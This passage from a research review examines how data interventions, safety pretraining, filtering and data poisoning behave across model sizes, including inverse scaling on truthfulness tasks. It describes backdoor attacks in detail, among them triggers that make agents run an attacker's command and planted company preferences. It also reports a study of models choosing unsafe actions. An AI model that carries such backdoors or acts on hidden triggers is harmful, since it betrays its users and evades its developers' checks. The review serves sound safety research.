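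Altering the training data could separate the effect of a number's frequency from that of its difficulty. A researcher could sort the numbers into pairs of similar difficulty, choose one from each pair at random, and replace some of the later documents that contain it with documents that don't. If frequency matters, the finished model should do worse on the chosen numbers than on the others. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether larger models depend more on frequency or are better at multiplication. Restarting the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 65,000 would take about 18,000 GPU-hours. Restarting later would take less compute but change the counts less.

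Nadkarni and colleagues tested this kind of causal claim by editing documents in three case studies, on factual knowledge, gender bias and multiple-choice questions. Their results support earlier findings that models learn facts partly from words appearing together, but the documents found by existing search methods did not fully explain the models' abilities or biases. An edit that changes a behaviour therefore shows that the edited feature is a cause, but not that it is the only one. If an edit has no effect, the search may have missed the documents that mattered.

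### Larger models can memorize faster but generalize less

A restart can also add new text instead of altering existing text. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Taxonomies* to test whether a model that learns a fact about one thing extends it to similar things, as people do when they hear something about robins and assume it is true of sparrows. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree of categories, where members of the same category share properties. They also gave one entity a property that its closest relative never had in the training text.

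The "induction advantage" measures generalization. It is the log-probability the model gives to the close relative having the missing property, minus the log-probability it gives to that relative having properties of more distant entities. It is positive if the model extends facts within a category more readily than across categories.

The researchers resumed training from Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints, such as step 50,000 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and restored the optimizer state and the position in the original text. Eichin and colleagues had to simulate Pythia's optimizer states in the study described earlier, so anyone planning a restart should check whether the state is available for the exact model and step. For 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 passages in each batch stated facts about the invented entities. Training then continued for another 5,000 steps without those passages.

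The models generalized along the tree. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the advantage disappeared, which is good evidence that those properties caused it. But the advantage shrank as models got larger, both across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and between the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The larger Pythia models memorized the stated facts faster but generalized more slowly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model that can quickly store each fact separately has less need to learn the categories. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly. A study that measured only how well models repeat altered text could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how model size affects the spread of the change.

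Each model kept the learning rate from its original run, and the larger models memorized faster even though their rates were lower. This makes it less likely that low learning rates explain why Eichin and colleagues saw no faster memorization in the larger models during Pythia's original training. But the conditions were very different. Sobotka and colleagues used batches of 32 passages instead of Pythia's 1,024 to save computing, so their 10,000 updates covered as much text as about 310 steps of the original run. The invented facts also appeared in every batch for the first 5,000 updates.

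They repeated the experiment with the original batch size, but only on the 160-million-parameter model. The model still generalized more within categories than across them, but more slowly and with lower probabilities for the invented properties. It is therefore unknown whether generalization still weakens with size at normal batch sizes. They also note that they gave every size the same amount of data and that larger models may need more. In the notation used earlier, they measured s for these facts but not t.

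### What a late change can't show about a change from the start

Restarting near the end of training shows how altered text affects a model that has already learned most of what it will learn. In the pronoun experiment, both restarts fall within the second pass through the deduplicated corpus, so the models had already trained on the same passages with the masculine pronouns in place. A model that had never trained on the original version might have ended up quite different.

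The late updates were also small. The learning rate had fallen to about 11% of its peak by the restart for the last 7% of training. Those last 10,000 steps account for only about 1.3% of the sum of learning rates over the whole run, and the last 21% of training accounts for about 5%. If a late change to the data has little effect, small updates may be the reason.

But altering documents late in the run can affect the finished model more than altering the same number early, because models tend to forget early text, as Hubble's timed insertions showed. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates of mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. In *Latent Taxonomies*, both the memorized facts and the generalization faded within a few hundred steps of the last insertion.

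In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same safety changes to the data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. The changes included rewriting harmful text to explain its dangers, adding examples of refusals and, in some runs, marking harmful passages with a special token. Starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest base models with ordinary sampling, but starting at 0% was best with a decoding method that avoids text likely to lead to the special token. A later start meant less altered text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

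The effect of timing can change with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on a corpus without most of its medical documents. Every 50 steps, they added an update designed to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to raise the model to the level of one trained on the full corpus.

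The experiments on smaller models varied when suppression started but kept the number of suppression updates fixed. Starting later made the suppressed knowledge harder to restore, but this advantage shrank as models grew. At 521 million parameters, suppressing from the start was about 85% as effective as starting after 60% of training, and it did less damage to other abilities. Restarting training late could therefore give a different trend with model size than training on altered data throughout, even if both experiments were flawless.

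### From-scratch changes at one size

Training from the start avoids the problems of a late restart, but it costs so much more that most projects can afford only one model size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they removed biology documents that could help someone make biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus, and they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use hazardous information if it was in the prompt.

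Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same size and token count to test whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They asked it to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios and recorded how often it chose the unsafe one. Some of the questions had matching documents in the added text and others did not:

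| Training text | Unsafe choices, matching documents | Unsafe choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop to single figures is too large to be noise between runs, and it also appears on questions with no matching documents. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, because each condition had only one seed and adding text throughout the run also changed the order of the rest. The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training.

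In base models, adding the text only at the end of pretraining changed choices more than adding it throughout. After post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout made unsafe choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only in the last billion tokens. For this behaviour, adding the examples late was nearly as effective as including them from the start.

Neither experiment shows whether its effect grows with size. The effect of a data change at size N is

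effect(N) = B(altered, N) − B(original, N)

where B is the behavioural score. A study at one size measures this difference once. The question of scale is whether effect(N₂) differs from effect(N₁), which requires at least four models. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, a change in the effect smaller than about 8 points could easily be due to chance, because four runs add noise instead of two. Tice and colleagues themselves say that how safety changes to pretraining scale is unknown, including whether a fixed amount of added text is enough for a larger model.

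Results from smaller models show that the effect of filtering can change with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a proportional design to train models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical text removed. They measured how much less computing a model trained on the full corpus would have needed to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. By this measure, filtering became more effective with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens about 7,000-fold.

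Glarou and Jaggi's results on how easily an attacker can restore the knowledge show a different trend for filtering alone:

| Model size | Tokens to restore knowledge, documents filtered | Tokens to restore knowledge, with suppression added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224M | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521M | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03B | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

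With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed to restore the knowledge fell slightly as the models grew. Larger filtered models may end pretraining further behind but also learn faster from new text. Suppression became much harder to undo at larger sizes, although the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model to limit the damage to general ability. The size trend for filtering therefore depends on whether one measures what a model knows at release or how easily someone can retrain it. *Deep Ignorance* tested both knowledge and retraining at 6.9 billion parameters, but its results can't simply be added to either trend because the subject, the filter and the number of tokens per parameter all differ.

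Adding smaller sizes would take relatively little computing. Tice and colleagues report that one run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If computing grows in proportion to parameters, training on both altered and original data at 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters would take about 10,500 hours in total, about half of one of their runs. But small models often can't do the tests. Rathi and Radford found that models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak at medical exam questions to show whether filtering worked, so they compared sizes by prediction loss. On Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, a model that can't follow the scenario would score about 50%, which would make it look less safe than the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model. Larger models would avoid this problem, but training on both altered and original data at 27 billion parameters would take nearly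 160,000 hours.

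## Training new suites to test data poisoning across sizes

In the interventions described so far, researchers change the training text, but in data poisoning an attacker changes it by getting malicious documents into the corpus that a developer collects. Many such attacks try to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests almost never include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

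Researchers describe the amount of poison either as a count, the number of malicious documents, or as a rate, their share of all training tokens:

poison rate = poison count × tokens per document / training tokens

The choice matters because developers train larger models on more text. If an attack needs a fixed fraction of the corpus to be poisoned, an attacker has to place more documents for every larger model, and the threat shrinks with scale. If it needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a longer corpus gives no protection.

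### Why released suites can't settle the question

Pythia and OLMo have no known poison in their training data, so there is no known trigger to test. Restarting a run with poisoned text provides a known trigger, but only for one stretch of training. It can't show how training on the rest of a corpus changes the effect of a few poisoned documents scattered through it.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a rare example of a deliberately poisoned suite, made up of English-French models in three sizes. The developers added harmless poison to the pretraining data so that certain sequences make the models switch language, then measured how often this works on 1,000 documents from outside the training data. The suite is good for testing backdoor detection methods. But each model was trained with only one amount of poison, so finding the smallest amount that works at each size still requires new training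 runs.

### What a purpose-built suite needs

Every poisoned model needs a clean counterpart trained on the same text without the poison, because the behaviour may occur anyway and its frequency may change with size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favours one company over a rival and measured how often models preferred the favoured company. A clean model with 65 million parameters did so 55.3% of the time, and a clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time. Without the clean models, that fall of almost 3 points would have looked like the poison's effect weakening with size.

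The suite also needs several seeds at each size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained each of their main poisoned models three times. One backdoor worked on 24% of test prompts in one 1.7-billion-parameter model and on 84% in another trained the same way with a different seed. Its success rate ranged from 0.5% to 31% across the 600-million-parameter models and from 88% to 97% across the 4-billion-parameter models. With one run per size, the 1.7-billion-parameter model could have looked safer than the smallest or almost as vulnerable as the largest.

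The behaviour should be measurable in base models. A base model will often just continue the text of a harmful request, so a backdoor for harmful compliance shows up only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, as Souly and colleagues point out. To test this backdoor, researchers would have to finish pretraining and then post-train every model before scoring it. Gibberish or a sudden change of language is abnormal at any stage, so they can test for it at every checkpoint.

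A base model's score can understate the danger of a backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues, the same backdoor worked on an average of 30% of prompts after pretraining and 92% after the first round of post-training, which taught the models the chat format used in the test.

Finally, corpus length has to vary. If all models train on equally long corpora, the number of poisoned documents is proportional to the poisoning rate, so comparing the models cannot separate the effects of the two.

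### Poisoning at a fixed rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, reported the first experiments that poisoned models during pretraining and tested whether the effects lasted through post-training. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Each of four attacks poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Three attacks were backdoors, which used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model prefer one product or one false claim over its alternative.

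The researchers then post-trained the models on example answers and on preferences between answers, and compared them with clean models. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The harmful compliance attack did not, although its trigger often made the models incoherent. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts and persisted when the researchers cut the poisoning rate to 0.001%.

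Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that made them repeat their prompts, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size, possibly because none of the models were fully trained. Their average score on eight benchmarks rose only from 47% at 604 million parameters to 51% at 7 billion, whereas the fully trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 56% and 63%. The models in the suite therefore differed little in ability despite their range of sizes, so if vulnerability depends on ability, the suite was unlikely to show a trend.

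The design also couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of the poisoning rate, because every model trained on the same amount of data. A rate of 0.001% always meant 1 million poisoned tokens. Someone who assumed that the rate was what mattered would have concluded that poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 100 million poisoned tokens.

### The same 250 documents at every size

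Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and double that number of tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and token count, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds each, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. The table shows how small a share of the corpus that is.

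| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this effect with perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to a typical token. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is improbable. They generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size and corpus length.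 With 100, the attack failed in every case.

The number of poisoned documents required did not grow in proportion to the corpus. The 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, needed more than 100. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on almost 22 times as much text, so proportional growth would have meant more than 2,100 documents, but it needed at most 250. The number of poisoned documents a model had trained on also predicted when the backdoor appeared during the run, and with 500 documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped for all model sizes.

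The 2024 results fit this count when converted to tokens. In the 72-model experiment, the smallest amount that worked was between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues clearly worked at 1 million tokens, but they did not report a clear effect at 100,000. The agreement is only rough because the two experiments used different documents and tested at different stages.

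The 72 models include no unpoisoned versions for comparison. The researchers instead compared each model's output with and without the trigger. This is probably adequate for testing whether the trigger causes gibberish, which a clean model wouldn't be expected to produce after an unfamiliar phrase, but it can't show whether the poison harmed the model in other ways.

### Restarting Pythia with poisoned text

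Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming training of the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its original run. They trained for 300 steps with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate. Each poisoned sample was less effective when a batch contained many of them, perhaps because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned text.

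They also started from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, using the same low learning rate each time. The backdoor worked reliably after four fully poisoned batches at all three points, so the amount of earlier clean text made no visible difference. But four Pythia batches contain 4,096 passages, so these runs don't support the specific figure of 250. The runs also lasted only a few hundred steps, which left the model little time to forget anything between poisoned samples.

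Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Its success rate fell over at least 1,700 steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed with clean text. The researchers tested only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule from them. In a run poisoned with five batches at step 142,000 and then trained on clean text to the end of the schedule, the backdoor weakened roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps but still worked in part. The poisoned model scored within 1 percentage point of the original on eight benchmarks.

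Count also mattered most when the poison came during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant model, on 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 training examples and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

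The learning rate had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo at a sixteenth of the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In a suite like Pythia, where larger models train at lower learning rates, this could make large models look harder to poison than they are.

### A planted preference

Graf and colleagues studied poison that makes a model prefer one company over its rival without a trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and they averaged the results over three pairs of rival companies. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the favoured company than its clean twin did. The last two columns show how much of the increase at 0.1% poison remained after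 instruction tuning, a round of post-training on example answers without any poison.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
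| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the effect in base models is about the same at every size, but at the lowest, 0.001%, it grows almost fourfold with model size. At a fixed rate, the largest model trains on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because its corpus is 20 times as long. This extra poison could explain the rise at 0.001%, while at 0.1% even the smallest model may already train on so much poison that more would not strengthen the effect.

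The published numbers allow a rough test of this, because a small model at one rate trains on about as much poison as a much larger model at a tenth of that rate:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
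| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the effects differ by less than 2 points, even though the larger model has 9 to 11 times as many parameters and as much training text. The fourth pair, 16.0 against 11.2, differs in the direction expected from dilution. Matching the rates instead gives larger gaps, such as 3.0 against 11.1 for the 65- and 709-million-parameter models at 0.001%. The amount of poison therefore seems to predict the effect better than its share of the corpus, for a planted preference as well as for gibberish. The poison in each run repeated the same 40 short texts, so the results may not hold for more varied documents.

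### Post-training can reverse the trend with size

Instruction tuning removed more of the preference from larger models. At the lower rates, the share that survived also fell with model size, from about 60% at 65 million parameters to about 20% at 1.3 billion. If this pattern continued, planted preferences would be a smaller problem in the large assistants that people use.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite for a backdoor in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, with the same learning rate. They then post-trained the models on example answers, preferences and command-line tasks, all without poison. They tested a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and an ordinary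 one that can occur there naturally. The table gives the success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary trigger, average single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
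| Rare trigger, average single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Clean models never ran the command. Poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and they performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. The attack's success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but how steeply depends on the number of attempts measured. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models were 7 times as vulnerable as the smallest models over 32 attempts and about 70 times as vulnerable on a single attempt.

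The two studies differ in too many ways for anyone to say why their trends disagree. One possible reason is that clean post-training rarely corrects a backdoor, because it doesn't contain the trigger, whereas instruction tuning reshapes the ordinary answers that a planted preference affects. Larger models may learn more from the same tuning, so they would lose a preference faster but keep a backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Nobody has tested any of these explanations. A direct test would be to plant both kinds of poison in the same models and give them the same post-training. The two studies' model sizes also overlap only between 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so the trends could in principle be different parts of one curve.

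Other results suggest that whether poisoning persists depends on what post-training covers. When Souly and colleagues tuned their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, its language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. This tuning trained the exact opposite of the backdoor behaviour, which a real developer could do only after guessing what the attacker had planted. Zhang and colleagues used more general post-training. Poisoning that made models produce gibberish survived it, but poisoning that made them comply with harmful requests did not, and safety training targets that behaviour directly.

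### Damage to the rest of the model

Poison might also make a model worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned models and clean twins with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ = (poisoned model's perplexity / clean twin's perplexity) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

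ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted for each model size. The poison rates were higher than in the backdoor studies because the aim was to measure general damage. Both C and a were larger for larger models.

With a larger a, damage grows faster as the poison rate rises and shrinks faster as it falls, so a larger model is not necessarily worse off at every rate. In an invented example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large model has C = 3 and a = 1.1. At a poison rate of 10%, perplexity rises by 24% for the large model and 16% for the small one. At a rate of 0.1%, it rises by 0.15% for the large model and 0.40% for the small one. Most backdoor studies use rates of 0.1% or less, so a trend measured at higher rates may not apply to them.

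The trend with size also includes the effect of training length. Halder and colleagues found that C and a drifted during each run, and they trained models of different sizes for different lengths. Their formula for the token budget gives about 20 billion tokens for the largest model, but their table lists 39.9 billion. The largest model's learning rate was also half the smallest model's. The differences in training length and learning rate could each explain some of the steepening.

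The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple argument predicts a = 2. A fully trained clean model sits at a minimum of the loss. A small amount of poison moves its parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The researchers argue that real runs stop before the model has settled in the directions where the loss changes most slowly, and that poison has a large influence in those directions. This produces a fractional exponent under certain assumptions about how many such directions there are. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters are consistent with those assumptions, but the researchers leave the link to full-scale training as an open question.

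### Why dilution weakens planted passages but apparently not backdoors

In the Hubble models, a longer corpus weakened memorization of planted passages when the number of copies stayed the same. The 250-document result seems to say that a longer corpus does nothing to a backdoor. One way to compare them is to ask how many copies or documents are needed for a given effect, and to write that number as

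n* = k × D^p / N^q

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and k a constant. If a certain rate is needed, p is 1 and q is 0. If a certain count is needed regardless of size and corpus, both are 0. Dilution means that p is positive, and a positive q means that larger models learn from fewer examples.

The main result of Souly and colleagues constrains only the difference between p and q, because their models and corpora grew together. The required count lay between 100 and 250 at every size, so it changed by at most a factor of 2.5 while N and D each grew almost 22-fold. This puts p − q between −0.3 and 0.3. Strong dilution could go unnoticed if it were offset by larger models being easier to poison. Hubble's larger models did need fewer copies, an eighth to a third as many for seven times the parameters, which corresponds to a q of about 0.6 to 1.1.

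The runs with half and double the tokens test p alone, since the model stays the same. They rule out p = 1, because a fourfold increase in text would then require four times as many documents, but they allow any p below about 0.66. If p were 0.5, the longest corpus would need twice as many documents as the shortest, and both numbers could fall between 100 and 250. In Hubble, where the corpus grew fivefold, the same p would require 2.2 times as many copies, which would be easy to see in graded scores. The two results are therefore consistent with the same amount of dilution, measured more finely in Hubble. The similar timing of the backdoors across runs suggests that p is well below 0.66, but it doesn't give a value.

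Saturation could also hide dilution. Hubble's membership scores were perfect at 256 copies for both model sizes, so they couldn't show any effect of corpus length. The gibberish attack with 250 documents was far above the threshold for success at every size. Any dilution would show most clearly at counts just above 100, where nobody has run the experiment.

There may also be real differences between backdoors and passages, though each proposed explanation is untested:

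- **Simplicity.** To produce gibberish, a model only has to learn one rule, and any random tokens will do. To reproduce a passage, it has to retain every word. The simpler lesson may survive more competing text. The agent backdoor fits this idea, since 2,500 poisoned documents produced a success rate of only 1.4% in a model with 4 billion parameters. But that figure comes from one seed, a rare trigger and a post-trained model, so it is not a clean comparison with gibberish.
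- **Rarity of the trigger.** Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so updates on clean text may do little to overwrite what the model has learned about it. A planted passage consists of ordinary words, which the model keeps relearning from other text. Against this, the Pythia backdoors did fade during clean training. The planted preference also followed the amount of poison more closely than the rate, although it had no trigger.
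- **Variety.** The 250 documents all teach the same association in different surroundings, while copies of a passage repeat the same words. Variety may help the association to last. The planted preference is again a partial counterexample, because its poison repeated 40 texts.

Planting passages and a harmless backdoor in the same models would separate these possibilities. The experiment would need a clean control and several poison counts between 50 and 250, and researchers would score both effects on a continuous scale. Small models would be enough. Training one set, made up of the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models at half, standard and double length, takes about 9% of the computing of one 13-billion-parameter run. Five poison counts with two seeds each, plus one clean set, would make 11 sets and take about as much computing as that run.

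### What the experiments cover

The evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant across model sizes covers two behaviours in base models, gibberish and language switching, and stops at 13 billion parameters. The experiments that follow poison from pretraining through post-training stop at 7 billion, and the only one that planted a preference at several poison rates stops at 1.3 billion. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, but the few results on such behaviours suggest that they do. In the agent experiments, poisoning 0.1% of the corpus took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed, yet the rare trigger worked on only about a tenth of prompts. No published suite has tested a backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code or adapt its actions to the situation.

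None of the suites included a mid-training stage on curated text like the one in Olmo 3. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of such a stage on poisoning is unknown. It could remove backdoors, since clean training weakened them in Pythia, but that weakening was slow and incomplete.

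## Testing truthfulness and robustness across sizes

How truthfulness and resistance to manipulation change with model size depends heavily on the test, because researchers have no exact target to look for, as they do when they have planted a passage or a backdoor. Controlled suites have produced fairly good evidence on a few truthfulness tests and on the robustness of small classifiers, but much less evidence on sycophancy, bias and toxicity.

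### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks where this happens, which drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. The organizers tested the entries on both private and public models, in case entrants had fitted their examples to the quirks of one model series.

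"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" proposes four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. A large model may follow a phrase it has memorized instead of its instructions. Told to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", it is more likely than a small model to continue with "fonder". It may imitate human errors in the training text, including the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests for. It may do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as ignoring the "not" in a question about what a beagle is not. Or it may pick up an accidental pattern in the worked examples. A small model that can do neither the real task nor the easier one guesses at random, so it can outscore a large model that is confidently wrong.

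McKenzie and colleagues plotted most results against the total computing used in training, which combines the effects of parameters and tokens. An Anthropic series came closest to a controlled suite, with eight sizes from 2 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Because the token count was fixed, more computing meant more parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on these models because Anthropic never released them.

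### The same tasks over Pythia's training

In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) ran a similar test on public models. They gave ten of the prize-winning tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA to the eight main Pythia sizes, all base models trained on the same number of tokens. They tested each size at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens into training. On eight of the twelve tasks, the 12-billion-parameter model got worse at some stage of training.

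A separate regression for each task predicts accuracy from the logarithm of the parameter count, the logarithm of the token count and the interaction between the two. The table gives the test statistics for seven tasks. A negative statistic means lower accuracy, and absolute values of 2.4 or more were statistically significant.

| Task | More parameters | More tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
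| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 |
| Altered famous quotations | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 |
| Breaking a repeated pattern | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 |
| Judging bets by their odds, not their outcome | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Repeating text without correcting it | 5.1 | 5.6 | −1.9 |
| Questions containing "not" | 0.8 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

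In the notation used earlier, s and t are both negative for the first five tasks. Accuracy would therefore fall with size in both a fixed-token suite and a proportional one, though by different amounts, so an unqualified claim of inverse scaling holds for these tasks within Pythia's range. The model sizes and token counts span similar numbers of doublings, so the statistics in each row are roughly comparable. On TruthfulQA with several true answers, doubling the tokens lowers accuracy about as much as doubling the parameters, so accuracy would fall about twice as steeply in a proportional suite as in a fixed-token one.

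The effect of size also depends on how long the models have trained. For the same version of TruthfulQA, the fitted formula implies that accuracy falls with size about seven times as steeply at the last checkpoint as at 4 billion tokens. Someone who tested only early checkpoints would have found a weak trend.

These statistics probably overstate how certain the results are. The regression treats the 64 scores for each task as independent, but they come from only eight training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other. The estimated effect of tokens also includes the effect of the falling learning rate.

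The pattern may not hold outside Pythia's range either. Chinchilla scored 14 points higher than Gopher on TruthfulQA. If s and t were about equally negative everywhere, the two should score nearly the same, because the gain from Chinchilla's smaller size would roughly cancel the loss from its additional training text. The decline with more text may stop or reverse in much larger models, or other differences between the two may explain the gap.

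*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) later showed that performance on six of the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks fell with model size and then recovered in sufficiently large models. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on all eleven became either U-shaped or flat. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the largest model still did worse than the smallest on some of the recovered tasks.

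Asking models to reason step by step also weakens the effect. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) did worse than a smaller one. With step-by-step prompting, the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost, but 96 cases still met the study's threshold for inverse scaling. The gap narrowed partly because the smaller models got worse. The study used released model families rather than controlled suites, so differences in training may also have contributed. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

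### How a final checkpoint can hide a rise and fall

Most studies of size test only finished models. Suppose a flattery score peaks at 40 in a small model and at 60 in a large one, then falls to 30 in both by the end of training. The final checkpoints would show no effect of size, although the larger model flattered more for most of the run. If the developer had stopped training earlier, the same suite would have shown a strong trend.

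In Pythia, accuracy at repeating text without correcting it generally rose with both parameters and training tokens, but the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training after being among the best. The regression did not capture this decline because it assumes each variable has a steady effect. In Anthropic's series, performance on this task reversed direction more than once during a single training run of the largest model.

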